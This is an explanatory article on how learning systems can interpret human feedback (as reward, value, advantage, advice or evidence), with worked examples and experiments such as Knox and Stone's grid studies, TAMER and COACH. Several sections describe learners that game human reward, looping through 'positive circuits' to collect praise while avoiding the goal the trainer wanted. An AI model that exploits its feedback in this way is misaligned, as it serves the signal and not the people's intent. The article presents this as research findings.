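# Is Human Feedback a Reward to Maximize or Evidence About Intent?

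## What a learner can take human feedback to mean

Human feedback is any signal a person gives about a learner's behavior, such as praise, a scolding, a rating, a correction, or a choice between two outputs. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models on tasks where nobody can write down a good formula for success. People can give feedback on a task they can't do themselves, as long as they can judge how well it was done. But the learning system receives a number or a label, and its designer has to decide what that stands for. It could be a quantity to maximize, a judgment of how good an action was, advice about which action is right, or evidence about something the person wants but has not spelled out.

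Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe an owner who wants a dog, Fido, to walk along a path into the house and stay out of the flowerbeds. The owner gives Fido a biscuit for every move toward the house along the path. Fido could treat the biscuit as something to collect, and walk toward the house to get more, or as a message that the step was right. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe the second interpretation as a comment on behavior, roughly "that was good" or "that was bad". A trainer's button presses can also be interpreted either way, but the designer of a program that learns from them has chosen the interpretation in advance.

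### Two tiles and a house

A smaller path will do for the arithmetic. Two tiles lead to a house. A virtual dog starts on tile 1, where its only move is forward to tile 2. On tile 2 it has a choice: forward into the house, which ends the lesson, or back to tile 1. The owner wants the dog in the house and gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. (On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, +1 is a biscuit and −0.5 a scolding.)

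The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- the states s the learner can be in (here tile 1, tile 2 and the house);
- the actions a open to it in each state;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the learner receives for that action;
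- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much future reward counts.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. On the path, every step succeeds, so every transition probability is 1 or 0.

A policy π is the learner's rule for acting, with π(a | s) the probability of choosing action a in state s. "Always step forward" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on tile 2". Reward belongs to one step. What a reinforcement learner tries to make large is the return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones marked down:

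return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward r₀ counts, so the learner is fully myopic. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away gets about a third of the weight of an immediate one. As a rule of thumb, a learner looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps in this case. With γ = 1, the learner doesn't discount future rewards.

The remaining definitions need a reward, so we will use one that represents what the owner wants. It is 1 for entering the house and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. This reward differs from the +1s and −0.5s the owner gives as feedback, and much of the trouble with human feedback comes from treating the two as the same.

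The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a now and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

Here the state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose in s. If a dog's policy is always to step forward, entering the house from tile 2 has an action value of 1. Stepping back from tile 2 delays entry by two steps, so its action value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stepping from tile 1 to tile 2 has an action value of 0.9.

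The advantage compares an action with what the policy achieves on average from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the dog that always steps forward, V on tile 2 is 1, so going forward has an advantage of 0 and going back an advantage of −0.19. If the dog instead tosses a coin on tile 2 to choose its direction, V drops to about 0.84, and the advantages become roughly +0.16 for forward and −0.16 for back. The advantages changed because the dog's habits changed, even though the owner's wish and the step itself stayed the same.

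### Bayes' rule and the human model

Treating feedback as evidence takes one more piece of mathematics. Let g be the hidden goal, the thing the person wants, and f the signal the person gives. Bayes' rule turns beliefs held before the signal into beliefs held after it:

P(g | f) = P(f | g) × P(g) / P(f)

P(g) is how likely the learner thought goal g was before receiving the signal. P(f | g) is how likely signal f would be if g were the goal. This term is the human model, since it describes how the person's goal affects the signals they give. P(f) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

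Suppose the dog on the path thinks it equally likely that the owner wants it in the house or just wants it off the flowerbeds. Suppose too that its human model is a fairly reliable owner, who responds to each step with a biscuit or a scolding, and nine times in ten gives a biscuit if the step fits the goal and a scolding if it doesn't. A biscuit for moving from tile 1 to tile 2 doesn't change the dog's beliefs, because the step fits both goals. A scolding for moving back does change them, because that step fits only the flowerbeds goal. The scolding has a probability of 0.9 if the owner wants the dog in the house and 0.1 if the owner just wants it off the flowerbeds, so the dog's belief in the house goal rises from 50% to 90%. If the human model were instead a bad-tempered owner who scolds half of all steps whether or not they fit the goal, the same scolding would leave that belief at 50%.

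### The readings side by side

The table gives the equation behind each reading. Its last column shows what an owner who cared only about the dog's arrival would signal for the steps from tile 1 to tile 2, from tile 2 to the house, and from tile 2 back to tile 1, in that order. These values are for a discount factor of 0.9 and a dog that already steps forward every time.

| Reading | Assumption about the feedback f | What the learner does | Signals expected on the path |
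|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | f = R(s, a) | Maximizes the return, counting f as reward | 0, 1, 0 |
| Action value | f estimates Q(s, a) for the behavior the person wants | Picks the action with the highest predicted f | 0.9, 1, 0.81 |
| Advantage | f estimates A(s, a) for the learner's current policy | Makes an action likelier if f is positive, rarer if negative | 0, 0, −0.19 |
| Advice | f = 1 if a is what the target policy π∗ would do in s, otherwise 0 | Adopts the actions labeled right | 1, 1, 0 |
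| Evidence | f comes from P(f \| s, a, g) | Updates its beliefs about g, then acts on them | Depends on the human model |

The equations for reward, advantage and advice follow *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), which calls advice "policy feedback". The target policy is the behavior the trainer has in mind.

The owner in the example gave +1, +1 and −0.5, which doesn't exactly match any row. Advice comes closest because it is the only row with fixed numbers that gives both forward steps the same positive signal and the backward step a lower one. An owner handing out reward would give nothing for reaching tile 2. An owner reporting action values would give as much as 0.81 for walking the wrong way, because a dog on tile 1 is still only two steps from home. That seems odd for a person to do, but experiments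 are needed to show how people really give feedback.

The rows of the table also overlap. The message-reading learner in Ho and colleagues' work uses Bayes' rule to infer the target policy, assuming that the teacher rewards actions that match it and punishes the rest. So advice is a kind of evidence, interpreted with a rather simple model of the human. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader formalism called reward-rational choice, which treats demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and even direct rewards as a person's choice of one option from a set. Evidence is therefore the most general of the readings, but a learner that uses it is only as good as its model of the human.

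Researchers do not always classify an algorithm the same way. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) puts the algorithm Advise under policy labels and TAMER, an early system for training an agent by hand, under reward. A longer survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), puts Advise under reward and TAMER under value. The earlier classification seems better for Advise, since its formula compares how many times an action was labeled "right" and "wrong". TAMER can fit under either reward or value, for a reason that also explains when the choice of reading matters.

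### One choice, then several

If the dog starts on tile 2 and the lesson ends after one step in either direction, the return is just r₀, so reward and action value are equal. Going forward earns +1 and going back earns −0.5. A dog that collects biscuits goes forward, as does one that looks for the highest value or the positive advantage. So does one that obeys labels or infers a goal, provided its model of the human links biscuits to steps the owner likes. Watching the dog choose would therefore not show which reading it used. Ho and colleagues make the same point about teaching an animal to press a particular lever once.

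A discount factor of zero has the same effect in a task of any length. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier paper from that group (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), compares a learner that maximizes feedback with one that takes positive feedback to mean "correct" and negative to mean "incorrect". The two can behave differently only if the maximizer gives weight to future feedback. TAMER ignores future feedback (γ = 0), so its model of the trainer's response to each action is also a model of that action's value, and it takes the action with the highest prediction.

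Now restore the full lesson, with γ = 0.9, and let the dog treat the owner's signals as reward. From tile 2, walking into the house earns 1 and the lesson is over. Stepping back first, and then forward twice, earns

−0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.21

A dog that adds up feedback over time gains more from the detour than it loses from the scolding, so it should do the one thing the owner tried to discourage. It gains again every time it returns to tile 2, so it may never go indoors. A dog that gets the same signals but takes each one as already a judgment of whether the step was right has no reason to make the detour.

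The readings can lead to different behavior in a sequential task, but they don't have to. Shah and colleagues consider a trainer who gives 1 for each action that matches the target policy and 0 for each that does not. If the task goes on forever, a learner that treats these labels as reward still learns the target policy, because matching at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … and each mismatch removes a term from that sum. This argument fails on the path because the labels stop when the dog reaches the house. Under the same labels, going straight in from tile 2 earns 1, while the detour earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the house sent the dog back to tile 1 for another round, stepping forward would earn the maximum at every step and the detour would earn less.

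Setting γ to 0 makes the two readings of feedback agree, but it limits what a trainer can communicate. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) separates the learning objective, which the algorithm maximizes, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants. The discount factor affects how much of the task objective the feedback can express. At γ = 0, the trainer can convey which action to take in each state but no more general goal, and so has to micromanage. At γ = 1, a trainer could specify the goal itself by giving 0 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. The learner could then find a new route if something blocked the old one.

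In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person says which of two behaviors they prefer instead of giving a number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two independent papers from 2011. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of it. For a language model, RLHF typically means fitting a reward model to people's choices between replies and then training the language model to score well on it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual procedure treats each reply as a one-step choice, with the discount factor γ = 0, so that reward and action value coincide, even though a conversation is a sequence.

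## Feedback as a reward to maximize

The simplest way for a designer to use the owner's +1s and −0.5s is to treat them as the reward. Reinforcement learning has many algorithms for maximizing reward, and they run the same way whether the numbers come from a program or from a person pressing keys. The owner doesn't have to write code, and the designer doesn't have to invent a new kind of learner.

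A better argument for this reading is how much a far-sighted learner could get out of the signals. Suppose the owner gives the dog 1 for entering the house and nothing for any other step. From that one signal, the dog can work out which way to go from either tile. Now suppose a wheelbarrow blocks the door, and the only other way in is a side gate three steps from tile 2. With γ = 0.9, that route is worth 0.81, which is more than any other option, so the dog takes it. A dog that had learned only "forward is right on tile 2" would keep walking into the wheelbarrow. If the gate were instead a short cut the owner had never noticed, the first dog could find it and do better than the owner had in mind.

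Knox and Stone see all of this as a reason to use a high discount factor. A trainer who can convey the goal may also need to train less, since the learner works out the steps. Knox and Stone expect the advantages to grow when the learner knows how its surroundings respond to its actions and can plan ahead.

### A chat-room agent and an artificial arm

Isbell and colleagues tried the approach on Cobot, a program that interacted with users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up sports, introducing two people to each other, or saying nothing. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, or give a weaker reward with a hug or a weaker punishment with a spanking. The learning algorithm assigned credit to earlier situations and actions in the standard way. It kept separate values for each user, and Cobot acted on a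 blend of the values for the users in the room.

Over five months, 254 people gave feedback on 3,171 of Cobot's 63,123 actions. Most gave too little for it to learn much. But for its most active trainer, Cobot learned to start a "roll call" (a word game in which people join in to agree with a statement) with probability 0.99, which matched that user's feedback.

By the usual standard of reinforcement learning, Cobot was nonetheless getting worse, because its average reward fell over time, even for two users whose tastes it had clearly learned. Some of the drop may have come from boredom, but satisfied users also stopped giving feedback. An automated reward function, by contrast, keeps producing rewards after the learner has mastered the task. A designer who judged Cobot by its reward alone would have wrongly concluded that it was failing those two users.

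Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), used key presses to train the controller of an artificial arm. Their learner has two parts. The critic estimates the state value V(s), and the actor chooses how fast to turn the elbow and wrist. After each step the learner computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

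which is the gap between how things turned out and what the critic expected. A positive δ makes the actor's recent choices likelier, and a negative one makes them rarer. The trainer watched a simulated arm with the target posture drawn over it, and could press a key worth +0.5 or −0.5. The controller's other input was a recording of electrical signals from a volunteer's arm muscles.

After less than ten minutes of training by a person, the controller kept the joints at their target angles for most of the test, which used a recording from a different day. That is a good result for a textbook algorithm and feedback given with two keys. But the arm was simulated and the volunteer was able-bodied, so the experiment doesn't show how well an amputee could train a real limb.

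The arm's discount factor was high, at 0.99, but each step lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and had a weight of only 0.13. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of six systems that learned from human reward. Cobot's was 0.7, two others used 0.75, and two more used 0.9. Programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely go below 0.9. As a rule of thumb, a learner with discount factor γ looks 1/(1 − γ) actions ahead, which is about three for Cobot. So the early successes came from rather short-sighted learners, although the best argument for treating feedback as reward is about far-sighted ones.

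### The positive reward cycle

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), suggest that the low discount factors were there for a reason, even if nobody had spelled it out. The two-tile path showed the problem at γ = 0.9, where a dog that treated the owner's signals as reward gained by stepping back from tile 2. For any γ, going straight in earns 1, while stepping back once and then walking in earns

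−0.5 + γ + γ²

The detour therefore pays more once γ² + γ exceeds 1.5. Solving the quadratic gives a threshold of (√7 − 1)/2, or about 0.82.

Every round trip from tile 2 earns −0.5 + γ and takes two steps, so a dog that goes back and forth forever has a return of

(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

This rises above 1 at exactly the same threshold. A loop like this, which returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward, is a positive reward cycle. Knox and Stone call it a "positive circuit".

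| Discount factor γ | Go straight in | Step back once, then go in | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.47 | 24.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | No upper limit |

The owner could try a bigger biscuit at the door, but it would have to be worth about 25 ordinary ones at γ = 0.99, and no biscuit is big enough at γ = 1. Harsher scolding works better. If the penalty for a step back is larger than the reward for the step forward, the dog loses reward on each round trip, so it goes in.

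That is easy to arrange on a path with one loop. In a larger space, the trainer has to make sure that no loop anywhere gives a net positive reward, which Knox and Stone think would be very unnatural for a person. Trainers also tend to give more positive feedback than negative. In an experiment they cite by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative ones in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was generally at its worst. In two of Knox's own earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those trainers were teaching programs that could hardly play Tetris.

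### What harmless praise would look like

Programmers had run into such cycles before anyone connected them with human trainers. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for heading toward a goal but didn't penalize it for heading away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters. The extra reward was meant only to help it learn, a practice known as reward shaping, but it changed which behavior earned the most reward.

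Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), worked out when shaping is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough measure of progress. For a move from s to s′, the designer then adds this to the ordinary reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the best policies stay the same. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a route that starts in state s₀, with each one discounted as usual:

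[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. If the potential is 0 wherever the task ends, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the learner started and on nothing it did afterwards. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) writes the result as

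Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value with shaping and Q the one without. Every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so their order can't change.

Under this rule, the owner's two +1 rewards determine the reward for stepping back. If the house has potential 0, tile 2 needs a potential of −1 for the step into the house to earn +1, and tile 1 needs a potential of −(1 + γ) for the step to tile 2 to earn +1. The step back from tile 2 to tile 1 must then earn 1 − γ − γ². The owner would have to scold with −0.71 at γ = 0.9 and with −1 at γ = 1. A scolding of −0.5 satisfies the rule only at the threshold of γ = 0.82, where the detour and the direct route give the same return.

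With potential-based praise, the dog gains reward for making progress and loses the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it undoes that progress. If an owner rewards good steps but is slightly lenient about mistakes, the dog loses less than it gained and can earn the difference repeatedly by making and undoing progress.

Even an owner who kept perfect accounts would have to add a separate reward for going indoors. Ng, Harada and Russell add shaping to a reward that already defines the task, but in the lesson the owner's signals are the only reward. If those signals were purely potential differences, the dog would earn the same return however it spent the afternoon.

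The 1999 paper also shows the converse, that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume something more about the task. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task. On the path, for example, the owner's −0.5 is safe at γ = 0.7. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that leave a given task's best policies unchanged, though a human trainer won't check whether their praise is one of them.

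### Six experiments on looking ahead

Experiments can measure how often real trainers create these cycles and whether the cycles spoil the learning. Knox and Stone report six, which vary how far ahead the learner looks, whether the task ends at the goal, and how thoroughly the learner plans. The counts below leave out people whose data the researchers excluded, for instance for giving almost no feedback.

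| Task | What happens at the goal | What varied | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Task ends | γ | 19, recorded earlier |
| Grid | Task ends | γ | 42 |
| Grid | Learner restarts | γ | 107 |
| Grid | Ends or restarts | Planning method and ending, at γ = 0.99 | 59 |
| Mountain car | Learner restarts | γ | The same 19 recordings |
| Grid with a pit | Ends or restarts | Planning method and ending, at γ = 0.99 | 59 |

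Mountain car is a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Knox and Stone used each recording to build a fixed model of one trainer's feedback. They had a learner maximize that model at 15 discount factors and examined the last 500 of 4,000 attempts.

At γ = 1, the car got the worst possible score with all 19 models because it never reached the top in the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars at γ = 1, and all five were driving in circuits. Some learners drove well early in training and then got much worse, presumably when they discovered a cycle.

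However, the original trainers had been teaching a learner with γ = 0. They may have adapted to it, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted learner. To address this, each person in the grid experiments trained a learner that already had the discount factor being tested.

The grid has 30 squares, and the quickest route to the goal takes 19 moves. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and asked them to teach a green robot "to find the water as fast as possible". The "/" key gave +1 and the "z" key −1. Trainers didn't see these numbers, but they knew that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. They could reward whatever they liked, such as each good move or only reaching the goal.

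The learner, VI-TAMER, takes TAMER's running prediction of the trainer's feedback, R̂(s, a), and uses it as the reward function. It then plans by value iteration, which goes through every square and updates its value:

V(s) ← the largest, over actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The program makes about 40 sweeps of the whole grid in the 0.8 seconds between moves, so the robot's behavior is always close to the best for the chosen γ and the feedback so far. If the robot does badly at the task, the fault is in the objective rather than in how well the robot maximizes it.

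When the task ended at the goal, performance fell steadily as γ rose. The gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 in how many robots reached the goal all five times was highly significant (p = 0.0006). The gap between 0 and 0.9 was smaller but still significant (p = 0.03), and the gap between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

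The balance of reward and punishment fits the explanation. At each discount factor γ, Knox and Stone could set a threshold for how positive a trainer was, such that no robot with a trainer above the threshold ever reached the goal and every other robot reached it at least once. The threshold fell as γ rose, so trainers of far-sighted robots had to be harsher to succeed. At γ = 0 all the trainers gave more positive reward than negative, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more negative than positive. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

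The grid is small enough that each trainer's finished reward model can also be searched for cycles. Knox and Stone found at least one in 35 of 42 models, or 83.3%. (They give 86.6% in the article's preview and 66.7% in the 2013 paper, but 35 of 42 is the count in the article's results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the first report of the experiment, gives the same count.) Half of the trainers whose feedback was mostly negative had also created a cycle. A robot maximizing undiscounted reward would therefore have avoided the goal under the great majority of these trainers, although all of them had been asked to get it there quickly.

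In that first report, Knox and Stone thought γ = 0 might be ideal for human feedback in general. If so, they wrote, researchers might have to drop the phrase "human reward", because it is easily confused with reward in the technical sense.

### Starting again after the goal

The later experiments address a problem with treating feedback as a reward to maximize. If a task ends at the goal, the learner is penalized for reaching it because the praise stops. In the continuing version of the grid task, a robot that reaches the water returns to the start and can collect more reward.

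The same change fixes the problem on the two-tile path, both for the owner's signals and for right-or-wrong labels. At γ = 0.9, always stepping forward now has a return of 10, while stepping back once from tile 2 and then always stepping forward has a return of −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. The step back lowers the return by 1.5 at any discount factor below 1.

General kindness stops mattering too. Adding a constant c to every signal adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. In a task that ends, the same constant favors whichever policy takes longest. (Restarting doesn't remove every cycle. A loop that earned more per step than the proper route would still win.)

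With 107 new trainers, the decline in performance disappeared, and trainers who gave mostly positive reward were no longer at a disadvantage. Most robots did well at every γ below 1, and the rate of complete success was highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time a far-sighted learner had learned successfully from a live trainer's reward.

Knox and Stone ran two further tests to see what the successful robots had learned besides the route. In the first, they started each robot from each of ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. Robots with higher discount factors may have visited more of those squares in training, which would also help. In the second test, an obstacle blocked the best path two squares from the goal. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found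 another way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

This supports the claim that a far-sighted learner can learn the goal as well as the steps, though ten of the 19 still failed when the route changed. Whether it learns the goal also depends on what the trainer rewards. A trainer who gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one conveys only a policy, even at γ = 0.99, and some trainers described doing this. Neither test measured whether a robot could outperform its trainer, which Knox and Stone leave as a possibility for later work.

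### When the learner can't plan over everything

VI-TAMER can update all 30 squares many times between moves. Larger problems have far too many states for that, so most practical algorithms focus updates on states near the learner's current one. To test the effect of this focus, Knox and Stone built a variant that repeatedly simulates possible 40-step futures from the robot's current square and updates the values of the squares along the way.

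The variant did much worse, even in the continuing task with γ = 0.99. Its median robot took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The variant also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap, because the number of possible futures grows so fast that even 16 times as many updates would extend the search by less than two moves.

Knox and Stone's explanation again relies on trainers giving mostly positive feedback. All values start at 0, so squares the robot has already visited look better than squares it hasn't. The robot stays near the familiar squares, and further updates make them look better still. The trainer can't praise moves near the goal because the robot never makes any. Starting with high values for unvisited squares would push the robot to explore, but a robot that wandered everywhere would seem to ignore its trainer,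 who might well give up. Knox and Stone suggest raising the starting values less, but they don't test this.

With this kind of planning, restarting after the goal did not significantly change overall success on the grid. It helped more in mountain car, where the recordings covered complete trips to the top. The version that continued by restarting did better there at every γ from 0.3 up, by about 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99, but its performance still declined from γ = 0.7 onward and was poor above 0.9.

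The last experiment put a pit closer to the start than the water. In the earlier grid, a trainer could get around the cycle problem by punishing everything, since a robot that only loses reward will try to finish quickly. With a pit nearby, that robot is likely to finish by entering the pit. VI-TAMER with restarts again did best on every measure. VI-TAMER without restarts did worse than the variant with cruder planning, with significantly fewer of its robots reaching the goal ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the cruder planner was less likely to find the cycles. If so, making a learner better at maximizing human feedback can make it worse at the task. They recommend a short-sighted learner for applications and leave far-sighted learning from human reward to future research.

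## Feedback as a judgment of how good an action was

The short-sighted learner that Knox and Stone recommend already existed as TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Its designers set γ to 0 because they expect the trainer to have looked ahead already. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a trainer who scolds the learner for a checkers move that loses no pieces, because the trainer knows it will end badly. An ordinary reward function for checkers gives 0 for almost every move until the game ends, so the learner has to work out which moves deserved the credit. The trainer's scolding already takes the consequences into account, which saves the learner most of that work.

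### How TAMER learns

TAMER first has to decide which action a signal was about. People take a moment to react, and by then a fast learner has done something else. So TAMER spreads each signal over the recent steps, using a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay. A step that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the signal h gets the credit

h × ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

Knox and colleagues use a gamma distribution with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. If a dog takes a step every half-second and the biscuit arrives just as a step ends, that step gets about 53% of the credit, the step before it 34%, and the one before that 10%.

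TAMER fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's signal from features of the situation and the action. After each new signal, TAMER adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error. This is ordinary regression, and it lets the learner apply praise from one situation to similar ones.

Finally, TAMER takes the action with the highest prediction. This works even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as they rank the actions available in each state as the trainer would.

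With γ = 0, the term for future reward drops out of the action value, so Ĥ(s, a) is also an estimate of Q(s, a). On the two-tile path, the dog soon predicts about +1 for stepping forward from tile 2 and −0.5 for stepping back, so it goes into the house. It ignores the biscuit it could earn again from tile 1. An owner who gave +0.5 for stepping back would still get the dog indoors, although a dog that valued future reward would exploit that owner even more easily.

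Knox and colleagues first tried the method in Tetris, where agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Several of the learning programs the researchers compared it with were still playing at random after 100 games.

### What it costs to look only one step ahead

Those other programs eventually did much better, though. The best cleared over 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Knox and colleagues expect the information a teacher provides to limit a TAMER agent's performance, and a teacher who judges single actions gives only a little at a time.

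Suppose the path had ten tiles and the owner gave a biscuit only at the door. In the middle of the path, the dog would predict 0 in both directions and have no reason to prefer either. The owner would have to praise steps all along the route and teach a new route if a wheelbarrow blocked the door.

On physical robots this can take more feedback than people are willing to give. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) compares TAMER with SEED, a system that builds behavior from ready-made skills. With the same amount of feedback, SEED learned all three long tasks, while TAMER never completed any of them. The ready-made skills gave SEED a head start, so the result is better evidence of how much work it takes to judge every small movement than of what the feedback means.

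TAMER's first versions also needed a short list of useful features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple model with a neural network that learns from screen images. It minimizes

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where the weight w is the probability that the trainer meant signal h for that step. The network also trains repeatedly on stored feedback, typically about 1,000 signals per session, so that each signal goes further. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The original TAMER, given the same images, learned nothing useful. So a learner can outdo its trainer without looking ahead, as long as the trainer is better at judging the game than at playing it.

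### The same step after different histories

TAMER's regression assumes a fixed function with one correct rating for each action in each situation. Its designers doubted this from the start. Knox and colleagues noticed that trainers accept a range of behavior as good enough, and that this range may widen when trainers get bored or narrow when the agent does better than expected. Trainers also tend to give less feedback as a session goes on, perhaps because their standards have risen or just because they are tired.

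MacGlashan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of its behavior.

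After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and +50. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing" at 0, to praise and treats. Each dog made three trips. It behaved as described on the first two, but on the third every dog behaved like an "alright" dog, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers then compared ratings of the first step of the third trip, which was the same in every group.

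| Behavior on the first two trips | Mean rating | Median rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. Ratings after bad behavior differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness can't explain this, because everyone had watched two trips. A learner that expects one fixed rating for this step can't learn whether that rating should be positive or negative.

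### Praise that fades, and praise that turns to blame

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the signal is closer to an advantage, which compares an action with the learner's usual behavior. This predicts that praise for a good action will fade as the learner adopts it. Let p be the probability that the dog steps forward from tile 2. Its state value is then

V = p × Q(forward) + (1 − p) × Q(back)

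Subtracting this from Q(forward) gives the advantage of stepping forward:

A(forward) = (1 − p) × [Q(forward) − Q(back)]

As p approaches 1, the advantage approaches 0. With the reward used earlier (1 for entering the house, γ = 0.9), stepping forward has an advantage of 0.63 for a dog that does it one time in ten, 0.16 for a dog that does it half the time, and 0.02 for a dog that does it nine times in ten. An owner who reported advantages would stop giving biscuits once the dog reliably stepped forward.

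The same action can go from earning praise to earning blame only if the dog has at least three options. Suppose that tile 2 has three exits. The door is one step away, the path to the side gate takes three steps, and a one-way ramble through the garden takes ten. Their action values are 1, 0.81 and about 0.39. For a dog that almost always rambles, V is about 0.39, so taking the side gate has an advantage of +0.42 and earns praise. For a dog that almost always uses the door, V is about 1, so taking the side gate has an advantage of −0.19 and earns a scolding. If the dog switches from rambling to using the door, the owner will start to scold it for taking the side gate, even though the owner's wishes haven't changed.

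Animal trainers deliberately reward a rough approximation of a trick at first and later stop rewarding it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behavior analysis manuals recommend this, along with gradually reducing praise and reacting more strongly to bigger changes in behavior. An owner who reported advantages would do all three.

The slider experiment fits the advantage account only partly. The advantage of repeating past behavior is 0, and the side gate resembles the "alright" route, so the account predicts a positive rating after bad behavior, 0 after alright behavior and a negative rating after good behavior. The ratings after bad and good behavior had the predicted signs, but a dog that had been "alright" all along got −18.3, significantly below 0. Perhaps those participants were comparing the dog with the route they wanted, or were annoyed that it had ignored their feedback on two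 trips. They had also been told that the dog was only "alright", which may have affected the ratings by itself. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behavior, but weaker evidence that the advantage function is the right formula for it.

### COACH

If feedback is an advantage, a learner can skip the model of the trainer and use each signal to change its policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues call their algorithm for this COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In the artificial-arm experiment, the learner had an actor that chose movements and a critic that estimated how well things were going. In COACH the person takes over as critic. After action a in state s draws the signal f, the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, change by

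Δθ = α × ∇π(a | s) × f / π(a | s)

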